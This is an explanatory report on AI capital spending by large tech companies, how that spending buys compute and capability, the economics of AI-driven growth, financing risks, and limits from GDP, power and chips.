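# AI Investment, Economic Growth and the Case for Faster or Slower AI Development

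## The question and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on the risks of advanced AI, uses the term in this sense. Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI include data centers, chips and power supply. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI capex. It is an open question whether this spending will lead to transformative AI. Two further questions depend on the answer: whether such AI would affect how well things go over the whole future or only over the next few decades, and whether people should therefore try to build it faster or slower.

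The definition is based on a system's effects and does not specify how capable the system must be. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. AI could meet either definition without meeting the other. A model as able as any office worker would not yet be transformative if hospitals, courts and small firms took decades to put it to use. AI might also transform an economy while still failing at tasks a ten-year-old finds easy.

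### From spending to decisions about speed

The case that capital matters this much runs through a chain of causes, with a decision at the end:

1. Spending buys compute, the computing work that AI needs.
2. More compute, along with better methods, makes AI models more capable.
3. More capable models speed up research (AI research included) and raise economic output.
4. Higher output and revenue pay for more spending.
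5. The growth, or the disruption that comes with it, leaves a lasting mark on the future.
6. In light of all this, people decide whether to speed AI up, slow it down or leave it alone.

*GATE*, a 2025 paper by the research institute Epoch AI, presents a formal model of the first four steps. One part calculates how many computing resources investment buys, a second calculates the share of work tasks that AI can do with them, and a third calculates the economy's output, some of which is reinvested. Building very fast costs extra in the model, as it does in practice. An imaginary planner picks the investment path that gives people the most consumption over time, so the results describe spending that would pay off under the chosen assumptions, which may not be what companies will do. The last two steps, which need ethics and political judgment as well as economics, lie outside the model.

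Each link can hold or fail independently of the others. Bengio and colleagues describe the spending as a bet on uncertain returns, and companies may cut it sharply if revenue disappoints. Progress would then depend more on better methods than on more chips, so it would probably slow but not stop. Spending could also continue but produce little further progress. Bengio and colleagues cite passenger aircraft as a precedent for such a stall in AI. Aircraft speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then leveled off at around 500 knots.

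Capable AI might also fail to raise output by much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" capabilities, which help improve AI itself, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could advance much faster than broad ones. Adoption can also be slow, even when AI works well in the laboratory. According to Bengio and colleagues, medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs three to five more years for approval, integration and training of doctors.

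The link from output back to spending does not require the whole economy to grow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" in the loop can be one AI company's revenue. A company that sells more can buy more chips.

The long-run trajectory is the path of how well things go over the whole future. Faster growth would hardly change it if people only reached sooner a place they would have reached anyway. The trajectory could also change permanently without an economic boom first. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects growth of about 5% a year until AI kills everyone. That would be the extreme case of an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

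An argument that depends on several uncertain steps is less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first five steps has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so someone can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion. This calculation covers only one route, though. AI could have lasting effects without every step holding, as Yudkowsky's scenario illustrates. Even certainty about all five steps would not settle how fast to develop AI. Someone who is sure that AI will remake the world has a reason to hurry if the change looks good, but also a reason to wait if more time would make it safer.

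### Compute, training and algorithmic efficiency

Compute is the computing work that goes into training AI models, running them and doing experiments with them. People also use the word for the chips and data centers that do the work, but it helps to separate the two because companies buy chips, which produce compute as a power station produces electricity. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ of these operations. All eight billion people on Earth, each doing one calculation a second without sleeping, would need about 400 million years to do that many.

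Training uses compute and data to produce a working model. A model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, software feeds the model examples, measures how far off its answers are and adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly better. Inference is running the finished model to answer someone's question. *The 50 Words That Explain AI* compares training to producing a movie and inference to streaming it. The comparison is a good one, except that a studio can stop once the movie is out, while AI companies keep training successors and have to pay the large upfront cost again each time.

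Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It rises as methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, just as the distance a car travels is fuel multiplied by miles per gallon. A developer with ten times the compute and ten times the efficiency has a hundred times the effective compute, and could have got the same result with a hundred times the compute and no new ideas. Developers can therefore spend money on better AI by buying more chips or by paying for research into better methods. The measure is rough. Epoch AI concede that it reduces all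 algorithmic progress to a single number, when in practice some improvements help large models far more than small ones.

### Elasticity and feedback loops

Much of the disagreement about AI and growth comes down to how strongly one link in the chain responds to the one before it. Economists measure this with an elasticity: the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. Take a bakery that hires 10% more bakers and buys no new ovens. If it then bakes 4% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is about 0.4. In symbols, if output Y depends on an input X as

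Y = Xᵃ,

then the elasticity is the exponent a. With a = 0.4, doubling the number of bakers multiplies the bread by 2⁰·⁴, or about 1.32. Twice the staff, a third more bread.

Elasticities multiply along a chain, so a low elasticity at one step reduces the effect on every later step. As an invented example, if 1% more compute gave 0.5% more capability, and 1% more capability gave 0.4% more output, then 1% more compute would give only 0.2% more output.

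Elasticities also change over time. If a bakery keeps hiring but has the same ovens, each new baker adds less than the last, and eventually adds nothing. The ovens have become a bottleneck, an input that limits output when the other inputs are plentiful. Possible bottlenecks for AI include electricity, chips, good data and human judgment. An elasticity estimated from last year's data can therefore be a poor guide to next year, especially if one input has grown much faster than the rest.

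A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which today's output becomes tomorrow's input, as when a shop uses its profits to open a second branch. In AI's economic feedback loop, better AI earns or attracts more money, the money buys more compute, and the compute makes better AI. A different loop runs through research, where AI helps to find better algorithms and those algorithms make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute. A feedback loop alone is not enough for this because, as they note, most technologies arguably have feedback effects of some kind, and most of them never accelerated in this way.

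### Growth rates and doubling times

Economic output is the value of all the goods and services that a country, or the world, produces in a year. The economic growth rate is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next, normally after removing inflation. Each year's growth builds on the year before, so a steady rate doubles output at regular intervals. For a growth rate g, written as a decimal, the doubling time in years is

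ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

A $40,000 salary that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years, most of a working life, to reach $80,000. At 30% a year, it takes less than three years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 |
| 18% | 4.2 years | 5.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

The top row is close to the world's historical growth rate, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* puts at 2.07% a year. The 18% and 30% rates come from scenarios in the same paper. The 30% scenario follows an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks AI could raise growth to 30% or more by the end of the decade. Writers on the subject often define explosive growth as 30% a year or more.

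Some forecasts give a total gain instead of a yearly rate, and the two are easy to confuse. A 7% increase in output spread over ten years is only 0.68% a year. If the gain then stops, the economy stays bigger but grows no faster than before. Fast growth is also different from accelerating growth. An economy that grows by 30% every year is growing fast, but its growth accelerates only if the rate goes up, say from 30% to 40%.

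### Where the ideas come from

The idea of a research loop is over sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine better than any person at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* quotes his guess that a good enough machine might cost, say, $100 million and could then work on a better one. The same paper credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with an early version of the money loop, in 1998, in which AI becomes much more useful as it nears human level, and funding rises in response. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that computer scientists had started writing down equations for an intelligence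 explosion by 1985.

Growth economists took up the subject in 2017. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the latest stage of automation, a process already more than 200 years old. They also suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve, which could limit Good's intelligence explosion. That September, the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto to set an agenda for the field.

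Accelerationism, the view that technological progress should go faster or that nobody should slow it, has a separate history in philosophy. In the 1990s Nick Land and a group at the University of Warwick in England wrote about AI as a force that would transform the world and perhaps destroy it. The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* quotes his 1994 line "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". *A Marxist heresy?* recounts that an opponent, the critic Benjamin Noys, gave the view its name in a 2010 book. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several readers asked what it was.

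### The main positions on speed

Some people expect AI to advance fast and welcome it. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text of the online e/acc movement, calls for helping the process along and opposes attempts to hold it back. Others also expect fast progress but want to halt or pace it. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping them, and the options Ord lists include monthly speed limits and enforced pauses. A third group expects gradual change, because organizations and regulators take years to adapt, and would manage AI as an ordinary technology, using tools such as safety rules and competition law.

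Each position combines a forecast with a preference, and people mix them in other ways. Someone can expect AI to develop slowly and want it to develop faster, for instance to get new medicines sooner. Someone else may care much more about who owns the systems than about the speed of development. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, an essay hostile to both e/acc and the effective altruists who often oppose it, argues that framing the debate as a contest between those two camps leaves out the people AI is already harming.

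## How much is being spent on AI, and how long the spending can grow

Five American companies do most of the spending: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capital spending was flat at about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023. It grew by half in 2024 and by more than two thirds in 2025, and company forecasts implied that it would double in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes these figures from company filings and adds its own estimate for 2027.

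| Capex, $ billions | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Total as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | – |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | 3.4% |

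The 2027 row is the least certain because no company had given a figure for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated the figure from leases, customer contracts and revenue targets. The totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The totals leave out xAI (now part of SpaceX) and several smaller data center companies, which together spent about $40 billion in 2025. The GDP shares are approximate because they divide worldwide spending by the output of one country.

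By late 2026 the forecast for that year already looked low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of third-quarter capex at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, 84% more than a year earlier. Those four now plan to spend $720–740 billion over the year, and Oracle's $65 billion brings the total to about $800 billion. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) adds SpaceX and finds that the six companies were spending at a yearly rate of $1 trillion.

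Klein also uses the national accounts, which cover only spending inside the United States. Business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Since companies always buy some computers, the size of the boom is closer to the difference, 1.2% of GDP.

AI spending is usually compared with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than turned out to be needed. Spending in that boom peaked at about 1.5% of GDP, by Wachter and Wachter's figures. AI capex was just below that level in 2025 and well above it in 2026. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, or $10.3 trillion in all. That would be a larger share of GDP than Americans spent in the canal, railroad, electrification,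 highway or telecoms booms.

Construction on this scale raises GDP whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment supplied about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US GDP over the year to late 2025. The spending adds less to GDP than its full amount because imported chips do not count toward domestic output and data centers compete with other projects for land and loans, as Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) explains.

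### What the spending implies about AI's productivity

Wachter and Wachter use the size of AI investment to estimate how much more productive companies expect AI to become. They reason that companies trying to maximize their value should invest this much only if they expect a very large increase. This method, called revealed preference, infers people's beliefs from what they do with their money.

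The calculation starts from a standard formula for output, Y, in the AI sector:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

K is the capital stock, meaning the value of the chips and data centers in place, and z is productivity. A company keeps adding capital until the last dollar only just pays for itself. Wachter and Wachter assume that a dollar of AI capital has to bring in 40 cents a year, of which 15 cents is the return investors require and 25 cents replaces equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. The extra output from one more dollar of capital is (1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3), so companies stop investing when

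(1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3) = 0.40.

Only one value of z/K satisfies this, so the best capital stock moves in proportion to productivity. If z doubles, companies want twice as much capital, just as a delivery company with twice as many drivers wants twice as many vans.

To find the jump, m, they then need the capital stock before the boom. In 2022 the five companies invested $155 billion. If that was just enough to replace the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, they had 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested $2,452 billion. The model splits this sum into replacing old equipment in the first year ($155 billion), expanding from 620 to 620m, and replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

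155 + 620(m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620m = 2,452

The solution is m ≈ 2.7. With any smaller jump, the investment would lose money.

The estimate depends on several debatable choices. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, m would fall to 2.4. Wachter and Wachter find that it falls to 2.2 if the equipment lasts longer than they assume. More realistic timing would raise it, because the model puts the whole expansion in the first year. Most of the real spending comes late, so less of the new equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027. Adding up the yearly figures at the same 25% depreciation gives a stock of about $2.2 trillion by then, or 3.5 times the starting level. Companies might also be building ahead of later breakthroughs, in which case the jump to date would be smaller. A range of about 2 to 3.5 for m seems fair.

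### From the jump to GDP

Because AI made up only about 3% of output before the boom, a 2.7-fold jump in the sector adds about 5% to GDP over seven years, or less than 1% a year. To get larger effects, Wachter and Wachter allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | Extra GDP once capital has caught up | AI's share of the economy |
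|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The labels come from the paper, and its "transformative" scenario, a one-time gain of 20%, is much milder than a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

The paper's abstract gives the range of extra growth by 2030 as 5 to 58 percentage points, but the introduction puts the top scenario at about 40. The paper does not explain the difference, but its assumptions reproduce both numbers. After three jumps, productivity is 19.5 times its starting level, and companies want nearly $12.8 trillion of capital. In the version of the model with construction delays, they close a third of the gap each year and have only about $4.1 trillion in 2030. AI output is then about 13.5 times its old level, and GDP is 39% higher. The 58-point figure assumes that all the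 capital is in place, which would not happen on this schedule until the mid-2030s, so about 40 is the right figure for 2030.

The capex data support only the top row of the table, the moderate scenario. The other two rows depend on the 50% chances, which Wachter and Wachter chose because even odds express the most uncertainty. They also checked that published forecasts for AI are about as uncertain. This is a reasonable way to lay out possibilities, but investors' behavior does not imply a one-in-four chance of an extra 58%.

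### Whether the companies are right

The argument is at best evidence of what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this, and also that the managers may be caught up in a bubble, as telecoms managers were. They write that the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the productivity boom doesn't happen.

Competition could also produce too much investment even if nobody is wrong about the technology. If five companies each build enough to serve a third of the market, together they build two thirds more than the market needs. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company separately, and get jumps ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This does not remove the problem, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers would expand in the same way as one that expects better AI.

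Revenue is a more direct test of how long the spending can grow. Fortune (2025) reported the consulting firm Bain's estimate that the industry would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing power, and would fall $800 billion short. Storm (2025) argued in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that the strategy of adding ever more chips and data must fail and that the AI bubble will pop.

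Since then demand has grown quickly. Wachter and Wachter report that by March 2026 Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year, more than double the rate of a year earlier. Microsoft also had $627 billion of signed contracts still to fulfil, though some of those are for ordinary software and cloud services. Ma (2026) reports in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance…* that Anthropic's cash flow turned positive in the first half of 2026. Still, Microsoft's $37 billion is small next to the $170 billion it plans to invest this year. Meta told investors that its Muse models are very expensive to run and can't be profitable until their cost efficiency improves more than tenfold, which it expects within a year.

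Reported profits may also overstate how well the business is doing. A company that assumes its servers will last longer can spread their cost over more years and report a higher profit now. Between 2022 and 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon raised the assumed life of their servers from four years to five and a half or six. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this cut the companies' combined yearly depreciation by more than $10 billion. Amazon later went back to five years for some equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development.

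AI could still be useful even if the investment in it is a bubble. US railroads grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and output per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Owners later abandoned about 63% of the track, mostly decades after the boom and largely because of cars and highways. Wachter and Wachter consider the railroads the closest precedent for AI. AI is riskier for investors, however, because a chip may be outdated in four years, so those who are right about AI but five years early could lose most of their money.

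### Who pays

Until recently the companies could pay for nearly all of this spending out of their profits. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that in 2026, for the first time, the capex of the five largest will exceed their combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in. Free cash flow is what remains of that cash after capex. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

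Companies fill part of the gap by borrowing, and some also sell shares. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all the bonds that financially strong companies will sell this year. In one week in October, Ma reports, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion in equity.

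Other arrangements keep much of the cost off a company's own books. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion. Outside investors own the rest, and Meta will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, up from $332 billion in March. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that such deals move risk around without removing it. A separate company set up to own one data center can carry heavy debt while its tenant appears to have little, but its lenders still depend on that tenant's need for computing.

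Suppliers also fund their own customers. Fortune reported a $100 billion investment by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, in OpenAI, which depends on such chips. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, received much of its equipment in 2025 on extended payment terms, chiefly from Nvidia. Such deals can make sense for both sides, as when a carmaker lends people the money to buy its cars. But they make demand harder to judge, because the supplier's own money pays for some of its sales. If the customer fails, the supplier loses its investment as well as a buyer.

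In January the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, judged the risks to financial stability moderate in its bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026). By November officials sounded more worried. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is now more likely to spread to others. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web…* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. That sum covers debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses. The Bank also says that AI investment has supported global growth and that the British financial system has been resilient so far.

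### When growth may slow

Most forecasters expect another large increase in spending in 2027 but disagree about what follows. The Chinese-language roundup *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) collects several predictions. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports another from the research firm TrendForce.

| Forecaster | Spending covered | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
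| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese companies | Up 60%, to over $1.5 trillion | – |
| JPMorgan | All AI-related capex | Nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Quarterly growth near zero by the start of the year |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | Up 50%, to $1.2 trillion | – |
| Entext | Hyperscalers | Up about 25% | – |
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies | – | Growth slows to 12% |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | – | Falls by about 10% |

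Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives a consensus forecast that hyperscalers' capital spending will grow from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly $2 trillion in 2030, or 19% a year. Ma quotes a lower projection, in which the five largest companies spend about $1 trillion each year from 2027 to 2030.

These forecasts deserve some distrust because earlier ones were too low. In January 2026 the four largest companies planned to spend about $640 billion that year, and by October their plans had grown by roughly $90 billion. Bruegel (2024), a European research institute, wrote that the world's AI hardware costs could pass $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. Klein's six companies were spending at a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, although that figure also includes buildings.

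If spending stayed flat, AI developers would still have more computing power each year for some time. At $1,090 billion a year, with a quarter of the capital stock wearing out annually, the stock would grow from about $2.2 trillion toward $4.4 trillion, the level at which all spending would go on replacements. Chipmakers would be affected much sooner, since their revenue depends on each year's purchases.

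### Running out of GDP

AI spending cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long. Suppose it rises by 50% a year from the 2027 estimate while US GDP grows by 3%, the nominal rate Wachter and Wachter assume.

| Year | AI capex, $ trillions | US GDP, $ trillions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.1 | 32.4 | 3.4% |
| 2028 | 1.6 | 33.4 | 4.9% |
| 2029 | 2.5 | 34.4 | 7.1% |
| 2030 | 3.7 | 35.4 | 10.4% |
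| 2032 | 8.3 | 37.6 | 22% |
| 2036 | 41.9 | 42.3 | 99% |

AI capex would pass a tenth of GDP in 2030. By 2032 it would exceed all private investment in the United States, including houses, factories and offices, if that investment stayed at its present share of GDP. By 2036 AI capex would take up almost the entire economy, which is impossible.

Much of AI's recent progress came from rapid growth in compute, and much of that growth came from rapid growth in spending. Spending can outgrow the economy only while it is a small share of GDP. Once that share stops rising, spending can grow no faster than GDP, and further gains have to come from cheaper chips and better methods. People sometimes call this the "running out of GDP" argument. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* applies it to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The essay puts the limit at about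 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. After that, it estimates, repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not give an exact date. These companies sell to the whole world, so world output may be a better measure than American output. The world economy is about four times the size of the American one, and a share that grows by 46% a year quadruples in under four years, so using world output would move the date back by less than four years.

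Commercial success is only a temporary exception. AI companies' sales can outgrow the economy for a while by taking revenue from other businesses, but the size of the economy eventually limits sales too. If AI capex were a tenth of GDP and growing by 50% a year, the economy would also have to grow by 50% a year to keep that share constant. Even in Wachter and Wachter's singularity scenario, the economy grows far more slowly than that. The argument therefore fails only if AI causes explosive growth, or if progress stops depending on ever-larger budgets.

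Investors' caution may slow the growth in spending earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that investors like to see returns from one project before they pay for a bigger one, and that bigger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time from starting a project to having a finished product. These longer waits would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from around 2030, when the trend at the time had it arriving, to around 2035.

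### Power, chips and local opposition

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt AI campus, which uses as much electricity as 170,000 American households, at $8.2 billion. The computing equipment costs about $5.6 billion, the buildings $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion. At 5% of the total, electricity supply is cheap relative to what it makes possible, and developers would gladly pay more for it. But they struggle to get it at all, because they need substations, high-voltage lines and a connection to a grid that may have no spare capacity.

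Van Nieuwerburgh expects US developers to complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, which would use about as much electricity as all American homes do now. JPMorgan expects the industry to add 151 gigawatts from 2027 to 2031 for $7 trillion, or $46 billion per gigawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the estimated spending for 2027 would pay for 27 gigawatts. The 50% growth path would require 90 gigawatts in 2030 alone, about half of what Van Nieuwerburgh expects by 2032, so a lack of power could easily stop that growth before a lack of money does.

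Chips are scarce as well. Klein describes tight supplies of memory and GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Most of the extra spending goes to a handful of manufacturers, including Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. Scarcity raises prices, so spending can grow faster than computing power. Meta gave higher component prices as a reason for raising its 2026 forecast in April.

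Some projects are already behind schedule. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late. The Chinese company Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers. Ma reports that smaller computing companies with weak finances face much higher borrowing costs and may have to scale back.

Political opposition to data centers is also growing, and Ma reports that it could slow construction. The market analyst Ed Yardeni lists politics, finance and physical limits as constraints on the boom. Ma also quotes economists at Oxford Economics, who think a national pause on new data centers is unlikely and expect state and local governments to have more influence, most of all in Texas, the Southeast and the Midwest. A project refused by one town may only move to another, but finding a new site with enough power takes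 time.

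## How money becomes more capable AI

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), they rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and much of the labs' money therefore goes to those companies' chips, buildings and electricity.

Anthropic's 2025 spending gives a rough idea of how an AI lab divides its money. Epoch AI estimated the total at $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's late-2025 projections. About 42% went to research computing, 28% to inference for customers, and the other 30% to salaries and everything else, which Epoch AI could not separate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

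AI companies must split the same machines between research and serving customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

### What research compute pays for

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes only a small part of the research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

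| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest pays for trial runs at various sizes, artificial training data, tests of new ideas and models that are never released. The shares are approximate because Denain and Wu estimate how many operations each final run needed, convert that into hours of chip time, and multiply by a likely rental price. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model's family, the share drops to about 12%. The shares also measure only spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably do more than a tenth of the actual computing.

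The price of a final training run is a poor guide to the cost of developing a new model. GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, even though OpenAI's research compute budget was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Copying should therefore also be cheaper than leading, because a follower can skip many of the failed experiments. One way to follow is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers experiment less, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

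### How fast compute and efficiency are growing

Epoch AI has estimated growth rates for most of the inputs.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Uncertainty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI computing capacity (January 2026 estimate) | 3.3× | 2.7× to 4.1× (90%) | Since 2022 |
| Capacity added each quarter (October 2026 estimate) | 2.5× | Not given | Since 2024 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | About 4× | 1.3 to 2.2 million chips at the end of 2025 (90%) | 2023 to 2025 |
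| Compute for the largest language model training runs | About 5× | 4× to 6× (90%) | Since 2020 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (February 2026 estimate) | About 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | Recent years |

The first row is the source of the widely quoted figure that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, summarized in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). That average includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release and the amount of capacity added grew about sixfold. Epoch AI now finds that new capacity has doubled every nine months since 2024, so nine months is the better figure for the current pace. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

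Leading labs have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. To keep quadrupling it, capital spending would have to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper.

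Epoch AI's fivefold rate for training runs is based mostly on older models. Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of between about 3× and 4× a year, while *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates 60×. MIRI measures how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. Matching a level is easier than reaching it first, because later developers can see what worked.

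Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the 10× in the table as a best guess and acknowledges that the evidence is weak. To estimate efficiency, researchers need each model's training compute, capability and release date, and they often have to guess the training compute. Many also assume that every lab has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. One critic calculated that dropping this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Researchers can't justify an estimate much more precise than "several times a year".

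### Measuring capability

To find out what all this buys, researchers need a measure of capability that works over many years. A single test won't do, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which treats models and tests a little like students and exams. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

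score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty gets 73%, and one two units above gets 88%.

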